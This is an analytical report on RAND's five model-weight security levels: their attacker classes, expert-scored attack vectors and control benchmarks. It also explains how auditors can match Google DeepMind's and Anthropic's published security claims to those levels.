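# Using RAND's model-weight security levels to audit AI developers' security claims

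## The five security levels and the attackers they name

The RAND security levels are a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, for how well a developer protects an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model from theft. They come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, published by RAND, an American public policy research institute. The report sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, defines a security level for each class and recommends measures for each level. Developers now cite the levels in their safety policies, and journalists and policymakers use them to describe how secure a company is.

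### Model weights and their theft

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and its abilities depend on them. A chatbot computes its answer by converting the user's text to numbers and combining those with the weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage.

The weight file contains the results of nearly everything expensive about making a model: the computing time, the training data and the researchers' improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but needs computers to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*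 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on protecting research ideas, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". Whoever holds it can run the model and train it further without doing any research.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. It can't do either with a copy on someone else's machines, and it can't get the copy back. The theft leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice it, and the thief can make more copies at will. RAND cited leaks of language models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and judged that at least one of them, arguably both, ranked among the strongest of its day when it leaked. A developer can't disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, so its security has to prevent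 the theft.

RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the rest of what a developer knows. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. A weight file of several terabytes is harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. As a result, the levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A developer could reach a high level and still be vulnerable to someone who tampers with a model, knocks it offline or misuses it through an ordinary account.

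### Why outsiders want a common scale

Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security private, and RAND accepted that each has to work out for itself who might attack it and how. But the harm from a stolen model may fall on the public, so one security team's idiosyncratic view of the danger can affect people well beyond the company. General guidance does not solve this problem. For example, the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets each organisation define its own requirements, so two companies can follow it faithfully and reach very different ideas of what strong security requires.

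Developers' safety policies have made a shared measure of security more useful. These policies typically commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation and research organisation METR, found provisions on weight security in eleven of them. A promise of stronger security is hard for an outsider to assess if it names no standard, and two such promises are even harder to compare. Comparison matters because one developer's care does little to protect the public if an equally capable model is stolen from a rival. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some of its safeguards reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

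### Five classes of attack

A claim of security means little unless it specifies the attacker, so RAND began by defining five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which describe attacking operations by the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind them. Each entry in the table is an approximate ceiling, covering operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" one of that size.

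| Class and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3: Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target. Insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
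| OC4: Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources |

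The classes are thresholds along a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years of work, and an OC5 operation takes several thousand. From OC4 upward, the team includes people who recruit informants and people who break into buildings, so a developer with excellent software security may still be vulnerable to insiders or physical intrusion.

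The dollar figures cover only the operation itself. RAND pointed out that states develop tools and footholds once and reuse them many times, so one more attack costs much less than building the capability from scratch. A $10 million operation at OC4 can therefore depend on investments many times that size.

RAND treats each class's title as an intuitive example of who might fall in it, and the description that follows "supersedes it". The class depends on the operation, so a capable hacker group belongs in OC2 when it attacks at random or gives the target low priority, regardless of what it could do at full effort. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. "Protected against nation-states" could therefore refer to either class, though their budgets differ by a factor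 of a hundred.

OC3 covers two different kinds of attacker. One is an outside group with money and tools but no inside access, and the other is an employee who has few resources but already has access, such as a senior member of the research team. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The measures only partly overlap, so the recommended list for SL3 combines those for both. A developer that can keep out criminal gangs but could lose its weights to a disgruntled researcher has defended against only one of the two.

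When RAND analyzes state attackers, it mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. A developer whose own government has a history of running cyber or physical operations at home would find it significantly harder to protect its model weights than the levels imply.

### What each level promises

Each security level is defined by the class of operation that it should stop. In RAND's words, with the longer ones shortened:

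- SL1 is a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
- SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attackers make a moderate effort or pick no particular target (OC2).
- SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions of that kind (OC5).

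None of the five levels guarantees complete protection, and none of their definitions quantifies "likely". The word "most" also qualifies the definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5, but not those of SL1 and SL3. That qualifier matters a good deal because an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a system that defeats most OC4 operations may still lose its weights to one of them.

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 describe what a system can probably do, but the SL5 definition describes what someone could plausibly claim the system does. That is a much easier condition to meet, because a plausible claim can be wrong. RAND had reason for caution, since in 2024 it judged SL5 to be out of reach and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it.

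Paraphrases of the SL5 definition tend to leave out its hedges. RAND's own introduction to the levels summarises SL5 as a system "protected from" top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, describes systems that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, omitting "be claimed to" and "most". An auditor who works from either paraphrase will test a stronger claim than the one in the definition.

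### What each level adds

RAND also compiled a benchmark for every level, a list of the minimum controls it estimated a system would need to meet the level's goals. A control is a single security measure, such as two-person approval. From SL2 upward, the first item on each list is that the organisation has implemented everything on the lower lists. The table shows some of the controls each level adds.

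| Level | Examples of added controls | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic encryption of weights; a log of who accesses them; multifactor login; a yearly internal review | No number set |
| SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; a penetration test by an outside firm | No number set |
| SL3 | A few central storage locations; interfaces that hinder copying; two approvers for sensitive code; an insider threat programme | Two |
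| SL4 | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; a security team of about 100; staff who try to extract the weights | Four |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network or purpose-built tamperproof devices; armed guards; nobody works on the system alone | Eight |

RAND calls a security layer independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer had failed completely. Reviewers are meant to test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. Higher security levels require more layers because stronger attackers hold more zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the vendor and the wider security community. One such flaw can defeat a layer without warning, and RAND assumed that an OC5 attacker can produce zero-days at a high pace.

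The demands also change in kind, as with the rules on copying weights. At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights between servers inside the company if every copy meets the same requirements. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, work on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave, or run any code they like on a server that releases data only at a very low rate. RAND's example rate is 400 kilobytes an hour, which is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model.

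SL4 extends the limit to every continuous connection between the stored weights and the outside world. It also enforces the limit in hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables, so that an intruder who has taken over the software still cannot raise it. SL5 allows two options. The weights may stay on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month by any route, including documents and discs. Or they may sit inside a specialised device that can run and adjust the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

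These rules must apply wherever the weights are used, so a well-guarded training cluster does not make up for a poorly protected copy in the research department. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the company's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation's premises.

### Two meanings of "SL3"

Saying that a developer "is at SL3" can mean that OC3 attackers, whether criminal groups or insiders, would probably fail to get its weights, which is how the level is defined. It can also mean that the developer has put in place the controls listed in the SL3 benchmark. RAND distinguished between the two and warned that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company that Lahav heads, likewise calls the benchmarks "preliminary" and says they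 only "roughly" achieve each level.

People who use the scale do not always say which meaning they intend. Google does so in a footnote, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which says that its own levels refer to "the security goals and principles in the RAND framework, rather than the benchmarks". News coverage also tends to describe the levels by their goals, but without saying so. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reports that the two developers were rated at or just below SL3, and explains that level as enough to keep out cybercrime syndicates but not states. A reader could easily assume that such a rating means an attack was tried and failed, but it might equally rest on a checklist.

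Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also has a "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, it adds measures to RAND's SL2 against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing (OC3 attackers). SL3 requires stopping these attackers, so adopting the measures does not by itself show that the company meets SL3.

The list of controls for a level can also change over time while the level's definition stays the same. Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's figures for the OC5 attacker but write their own controls for SL5, as additions to an existing NIST catalogue. Their first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and it covers sabotage and disruption as well as theft. SL5 therefore has two lists of controls, and a developer could satisfy one but fall short on the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint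 the five definitions unchanged and add further controls to protect research ideas. They note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, so a developer that claims only "level 4" hasn't specified what it protects at that level.

An auditor can inspect settings, logs and contracts, and test the listed controls, to confirm that each one is in place and works as described. A control confirmed this way is an implemented control. The definition of a level, however, requires demonstrated resistance, which is evidence that attackers of a stated capacity fail to obtain the weights. The central question in auditing against the RAND levels is whether confirming the controls establishes that resistance.

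At SL3, a developer can at least test its security by paying ten experienced professionals to attack it for several months on a budget of up to $1 million, and by giving some of them an employee's credentials. Nobody can hire a thousand specialists with access that a state has built up over decades to rehearse an OC5 operation, so an auditor has to rely far more heavily on the list at the top of the scale, where a theft would matter most.

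## How RAND assigned controls to levels

RAND based its benchmarks on expert judgement and evidence of past attacks. It did not test them by attacking companies that had the listed controls in place. What an auditor can conclude from a present or missing control therefore depends on how RAND chose that control. RAND defined the attacker classes, listed the attack vectors, scored how feasible each vector was for each class, and then assigned controls to levels.

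### The experts

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its report's methods chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. More than half of the experts had worked for the kind of company that outsiders now rate on the scale. They knew what was practical inside an AI company, but they may have preferred controls that their colleagues would accept.

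The first interviews were informal, and the questions varied with each person's expertise. RAND asked which attack vectors AI companies underestimated, which controls deserved priority and who else it should talk to. It also asked what each expert would most advocate, "taking into account both the security benefits and the costs", including lost productivity. The answers to that question concern which controls are worth adopting, which differs somewhat from which controls would stop a given attacker. RAND later sent experts drafts of the classes, vectors, scores and benchmarks, and asked for corrections. It warned that not every expert necessarily supported every recommendation in the report.

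### The attack vectors and their scores

An attack vector is a way of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw. RAND collected candidates from the literature and from the experts, and looked for a real case of each. A vector could also qualify without a public case if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several testified that it had happened in secret. Most of the final 38 vectors have documented cases. For example, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

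RAND then asked the experts how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The table below gives one example from each of the nine categories of vector, with RAND's published scores. The last column shows the level at which the score first rises above 1.

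| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering, such as fake emails | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Deliberate backdoors in security products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | SL4 |
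| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| AI-specific (5) | Model extraction (recovering weights through queries) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
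| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. RAND showed experts tentative scores and encouraged them to concentrate on the ones they thought wrong. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND revised the scores and held workshops where experts could discuss them in person. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are not true averages but what RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. The published table gives one figure per cell, without a range or a count of respondents, so readers cannot tell from it how far the experts agreed on a score.

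### The assignment rule

RAND assigns a control to the lowest security level whose attacker class can feasibly use the vector that the control guards against. RAND counts a vector as feasible if its score is above 1.

Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for attacker classes OC1 to OC5. An attacker in OC1 or OC2 has at most a 20 percent chance of success, while one in OC3 has a 60 to 80 percent chance. OC3 is the lowest class with a score above 1, so controls against bribery start at SL3. They include background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. SL3 also limits how many people a briber could usefully approach, by allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. RAND acknowledges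 that SL2 does not consider insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The rule adds ten of the 38 vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. The vectors added at SL3 include bribery, extortion, eavesdropping and direct physical access to sensitive systems. RAND's text counts eight vectors that are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table shows nine.

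The threshold leaves some risk uncovered, because a score of 1 can mean a nearly one in five chance of success. Getting an agent hired by the company, which RAND calls candidate placement, scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4. The rule therefore requires no control against planted employees at SL3, even if a criminal group has a 15 percent chance of placing one. The background checks at SL3 may still catch some planted employees.

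RAND also did not follow the rule strictly. The rule would put every control against bribery at SL3, but SL4 adds vetting modelled on the US programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. Controls against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its timing or electromagnetic emissions, are also split between levels. These attacks first score above 1 at OC4, but SL4 requires protection against only the simplest ones that use such emissions. SL5 adds the stronger defence of putting noise and delays into outside connections.

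RAND says the scores "informed" its assignment of controls to levels, but it also considered how controls interact, the need for backup when one fails, and other factors not tied to any single attack vector. It revised the lists over several rounds of consultation and looked for reasonable compromises where experts disagreed, without "a strict formulaic process". Some controls do not correspond to a particular vector, such as the SL3 requirement for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger.

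As a result, an auditor can't rebuild the benchmarks from the scores, and will sometimes have to work out what a control is for. RAND labels its groups of controls with the matching functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, but not with the attack vectors they address. A control's purpose matters most when a developer offers a substitute, since the auditor has to know which attack the original was supposed to stop.

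### What the scores measure

RAND defined success for the experts so that they would all answer the same question. It asked them to estimate the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against a single target. The target was an average technology company with only the security available everywhere, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. If the attack consisted of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

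An attack counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker reach the weights, even if more steps remained. Breaking into a random laptop with no useful permissions did not count. The estimate also depended on whether the weakness existed, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability. An armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4, which may be due as much to the political consequences of raiding a data centre as to the difficulty.

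Each score describes the member of the class who is best at that particular attack. This makes the OC3 column hard to interpret, because the class includes both criminal groups and employees. For example, direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 3, but the table does not show whether the experts had in mind a burglar or a researcher with a badge. A developer that worries mainly about criminal groups, or mainly about employees, can't use that column to estimate its risk.

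The scores describe feasibility in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, namely social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks.

None of this gives the probability of theft from a company that has a benchmark in place. Suppose an auditor has confirmed every SL3 control and wants to know how likely a criminal group is to get the weights through bribery. The table's figure of 60 to 80 percent is for a company with SL1 protection, which has no insider threat programme and no limit on how many people may copy the weights. The SL3 controls should reduce the chance, but RAND did not publish a second set of scores to show by how much.

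Even for the SL1 company, the figure is not the chance of theft, because a bribed employee may provide only one step of a longer attack. Multiplying the scores for successive steps would not give the chance of theft either, because the steps depend on each other. For example, an attacker who has bribed an administrator will find it much easier to obtain passwords. The attacker can also try another vector if one fails, and repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success.

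Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went further in their 2026 study of how to protect research ideas. They asked experts to judge both how feasible each attack was and how well it could be mitigated, then compared the two in "gap scores" to find levels that were too weak or too strong. These scores take defences into account, but they are still based on expert opinion and concern ideas rather than weights, so an auditor can't use them as a measured failure rate for weight security.

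### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. According to RAND, their opinions varied relatively little on software flaws, stolen credentials and access control, but varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. They were especially divided on side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. Most agreed only that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Although insiders can use vectors in many categories, the experts generally agreed that they pose a serious risk.

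Experts also disagreed more about the benchmarks for higher levels. They agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. For SL3 they argued over details, such as whether to make the level slightly stricter or looser, or add or remove a few controls. For SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what security against attackers at those levels would require. At one extreme, some experts thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every class of attacker. If so, an SL4 audit requires a great deal that the developer does not need. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case passing an SL5 audit perfectly is little evidence that the weights are safe from OC5.

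Two of the disputes concern controls central to the scheme. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for instance to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND answered that restricted interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity. Experts also had a "heated debate" about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND still made the limits one of the options at SL3 and a requirement at SL4.

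RAND listed some controls despite serious doubts about them. SL3 calls for honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. It also considers most of the AI-specific defences less reliable than the other controls. Confidential computing, which keeps weights inside protected hardware while the model runs, was not yet ready for production use in 2024. RAND still listed it at SL4 because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

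The experts agreed more about which controls to list than about which ones matter most. RAND doesn't weight the controls by importance, so an auditor who finds two missing at SL4 can't use its framework to tell whether the gap is trivial or decisive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also decided against ranking controls within a level.

RAND's experts agreed on the lower two levels but disagreed about the costly measures at higher levels. Those with a traditional cybersecurity background questioned some advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielding against emissions, which those from the intelligence community mostly considered essential. Neither side generally denied the cost of strict measures or the security need for them. Much of the disagreement was about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organisation, which an auditor can't settle by inspecting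 controls.

### What passing and failing show

RAND says that the benchmarks are for information only and should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. It also says that they are not a standard or a compliance regime. SL3 refers to a US defence certification for contractors, but RAND says that this means only the certification's measures, not its assessment process. RAND also warns that a very prescriptive framework can shift attention from an organisation's needs to a predefined list.

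The levels can still support some kinds of assessment. RAND hopes organisations will use them to judge whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level. It also says a benchmark can help show whether a company "consistently falls short" of what experts expect, as opposed to reaching similar goals in a slightly different way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this wording almost unchanged two years later.

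If the lists are minimum requirements, as RAND estimates, failing one is stronger evidence of weak security than passing it is of strong security. A developer that lacks much of the SL3 benchmark probably can't stop OC3 attackers, but one that has all of it may still be missing something the list doesn't mention. RAND gives several reasons to expect such omissions. It assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It also did not score attackers' skill at combining vectors.

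Failing the SL3 benchmark can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose that 90 percent of the companies that could stop OC3 attackers have substantially all of the benchmark in place, as do 40 percent of those that could not. An auditor who initially sees a 50 percent chance that a company could stop these attackers should raise that to about 69 percent after a pass, but lower it to about 14 percent after a fail. The real percentages are unknown, and the asymmetry depends on companies that could stop the attackers rarely failing the benchmark.

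That condition is why RAND's word "consistently" matters. Under a strict reading, a developer fails SL3 if it has no honeypots, although many of the experts would not have objected to leaving them out. The list has dozens of items, so even a very secure company will probably differ from it somewhere. If the auditor counts every difference as a failure, secure companies will fail often, and failing will be much weaker evidence of poor security. A pattern of missing controls with nothing in their place is far stronger evidence. Even one gap can matter a great deal if it leaves a whole route to the weights open, because RAND does not think that strength elsewhere makes up for it.

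Failing to meet a benchmark is also weaker evidence of insecurity at the top of the scale. The experts largely agreed on what a company needs at SL1 and SL2, so a company that falls well short would struggle to dispute the finding. At SL4, it could reply that some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was sufficient. An auditor who finds no hardware limit on outgoing data should still report that the developer falls short of the SL4 benchmark, but needs further evidence to conclude that OC4 attackers could get the weights, such as a test in which a team gets data out.

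## Matching a developer's claim to a level

Most developers describe their security in their own words, and two claims that sound alike can concern different models, buildings and attackers. An auditor therefore has to establish what a developer has claimed before testing it. Restating every claim in the same six parts lets the auditor compare claims with RAND's levels and with each other.

### Six parts of a security claim

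1. Which weights? Developers often reserve their stronger protections for their most capable models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as needing its stronger safeguards, but not the smaller Haiku 4.5. Product names can also mislead. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, so a thief who copies one has both.
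2. Which environments? A claim may cover all five of RAND's settings, from training to other organisations' premises, or only some of them. Anthropic served its main models in February both directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a claim about its own offices would leave out a good deal.
3. Which attackers should fail?
4. Which attackers does the developer exclude? The answer is often in a footnote or an appendix.
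5. Which date? A policy has an effective date, while a report has a publication date and an earlier date up to which its facts hold.
6. Does the developer promise an outcome or a list of controls? "Criminal groups will probably fail to steal the weights" is an outcome. "Two people must approve access" is a control.

If the developer hasn't answered one of these questions, the auditor should write "not stated" and ask the developer rather than guess. The auditor can then compare the third and fourth answers with RAND's attacker classes. A claim matches a level if it covers the whole class that defines the level, and all lower classes, everywhere the developer keeps the weights. The verb also matters, because measures "designed to address" an attacker may fall short of a system that "can likely thwart" one.

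Matching a claim to a security level shows only what the developer has claimed. An audit of that claim could confirm at most that level, and the developer's actual security may be better or worse.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind cites RAND's levels by number, which makes its claims the easiest to match. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and recommends a security level for each. The table compares three versions of the framework, with simplified threshold descriptions because Google reworded several thresholds between versions.

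| What the model can do | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Help with serious cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI research | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

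These are recommendations for the whole industry, not descriptions of Google's present security. Google DeepMind calls each level the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply" to a model at that threshold, and adds that its own security may often exceed it. For fully automated research, it recommends SL4 but stresses that the whole field must take this on. A journalist who reads the table as "Google protects its models at SL4" would be mistaking a recommendation for a future model for a description of the company's current security.

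Google will accept the risk of a model that has crossed a threshold if the weights have the recommended level of security, or if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate. One ground it gives for that judgment is that the security matches or exceeds what other models with similar capabilities receive. Another is that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Version 3.0 of the framework introduced these conditions with the words "if, for example". Version 3.1 dropped those words, so the list now looks more like a complete set, but it still allows less than the recommended level. Google could therefore comply with its framework while giving a model that crosses the biological threshold less than SL2+ security, as long as rivals protect similar models no better.

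All three versions adopt RAND's goals but not its benchmarks, so an auditor can't fault Google under its own framework for lacking a particular control. Even the reference to goals is loose, since Google DeepMind recommended controls "at a level generally aligned with" the RAND level in version 2.0 and kept the phrase in a footnote to version 3.1. Version 3.0 addressed the theft of weights, and version 3.1 goes beyond RAND's levels by also covering their unauthorised modification.

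The claim for the first three thresholds has roughly these six parts. As of 17 April 2026, Google recommends SL2 security, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders, for the weights of any model that crosses one of these thresholds. Google does not distinguish between environments. It excludes no attacker by name, though in the case of cyberattacks it argues that security beyond SL2+ is probably not worth the harm to innovation, even if well-resourced states might want the model. It states a goal and gives examples of controls.

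To learn what Google has done, an auditor needs a further statement that a named model has crossed a threshold and that its weights have the corresponding protection.

### How much of SL3 "Security Level 2+" covers

Google recommends SL3 separately for models that accelerate AI research, so it evidently regards SL3 as more demanding than SL2+. SL2+ looks like SL3 if judged only by the attackers named, because its extra measures address both kinds of OC3 attacker.

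The difference lies in the controls. Google's examples for SL2+ are:

- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- a review of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

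For SL3, Google adds measures to prevent "unilateral access", harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes similar controls, such as two approvers for sensitive code and interfaces that hinder copying.

SL2+ is weakest against the insiders who already have the most access. A researcher could pass a background check, behave normally at work and then decide to copy the weights. The SL2+ measures might have screened this person out earlier, and the insider team might notice the copying, but none of Google's examples would stop one authorised person from acting alone. The controls Google adds at SL3 are meant to prevent this.

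It covers more of SL3 against outside groups. Simulated attacks and round-the-clock response are useful against a criminal gang, and the simulation results would be direct evidence of resistance if Google ran the simulations at OC3 scale and published them. But Google lists these examples under "may include", so they do not commit it to any particular measure.

Google's reasons for the biological threshold do not fully fit the new level. In version 3.0, Google argued that the people who would gain most from such a model were unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3 groups, which was a reason to stop at SL2. Version 3.1 keeps this argument almost word for word but recommends extra measures against attackers at roughly the OC3 level. Google does not say in the framework whether it expects SL2+ to stop these attackers or only to make theft harder for them. An auditor can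 most safely read SL2+ as meeting SL2 in full and addressing the same attackers as SL3, but without matching SL3's strength.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 and the attackers it leaves out

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is its baseline, and ASL-3 is a stronger set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The scale developed separately from RAND's, so the matching number does not mean that ASL-3 is equivalent to SL3.

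The current policy contains little about how strong this protection is. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It has stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future levels because it found them too rigid. It prefers to specify the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should address, which resembles Google's choice of goals over benchmarks. The details are now in the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

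The February 2026 report contains the fullest description of the attackers. Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 safeguards aim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and named criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies among those it covers. It then excluded:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new chains of attack or by compromising an insider
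- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attack chains using zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August again limits ASL-3 to protection against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, and excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who have new zero-day chains. It also reportedly states that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those insiders and state attackers. An auditor can give this admission more weight than a claim of strong security because it runs against Anthropic's interest.

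The first exclusion barely weakens Anthropic's match with SL3, because a state programme aimed at one company will usually belong in OC4 or OC5, which SL3 is not meant to stop. The second is harder to compare with RAND's levels, because Anthropic classifies attackers by identity and RAND classifies operations by the resources they use. Suppose one of the ten groups spends $500,000 and three months on an attack with eight people. RAND's figures make that an OC3 operation, which SL3 should probably defeat, but Anthropic excludes the group however much it spends. The auditor should record this as a small gap and ask whether Anthropic meant to exclude such groups even when they make a modest effort.

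The exclusion of insiders matters much more. In the February report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as those who "have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process the weights. This definition depends on access, not skill, so a skilled hacker who neither has access nor can request it counts as unsophisticated. It therefore excludes almost exactly the insiders whom RAND places in OC3. The "unsophisticated insiders" who remain in scope have no legitimate way to reach the weights, so covering them does little to bring the claim closer to SL3.

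Another passage in the same report has a narrower exclusion, covering only "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access". Under that wording, an ordinary employee who could only request temporary access might still be in scope. To settle this, an auditor would need to know which definition applies and how many people can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 benchmark caps the number of people who may copy the weights, but Anthropic's public description gives no comparable figure.

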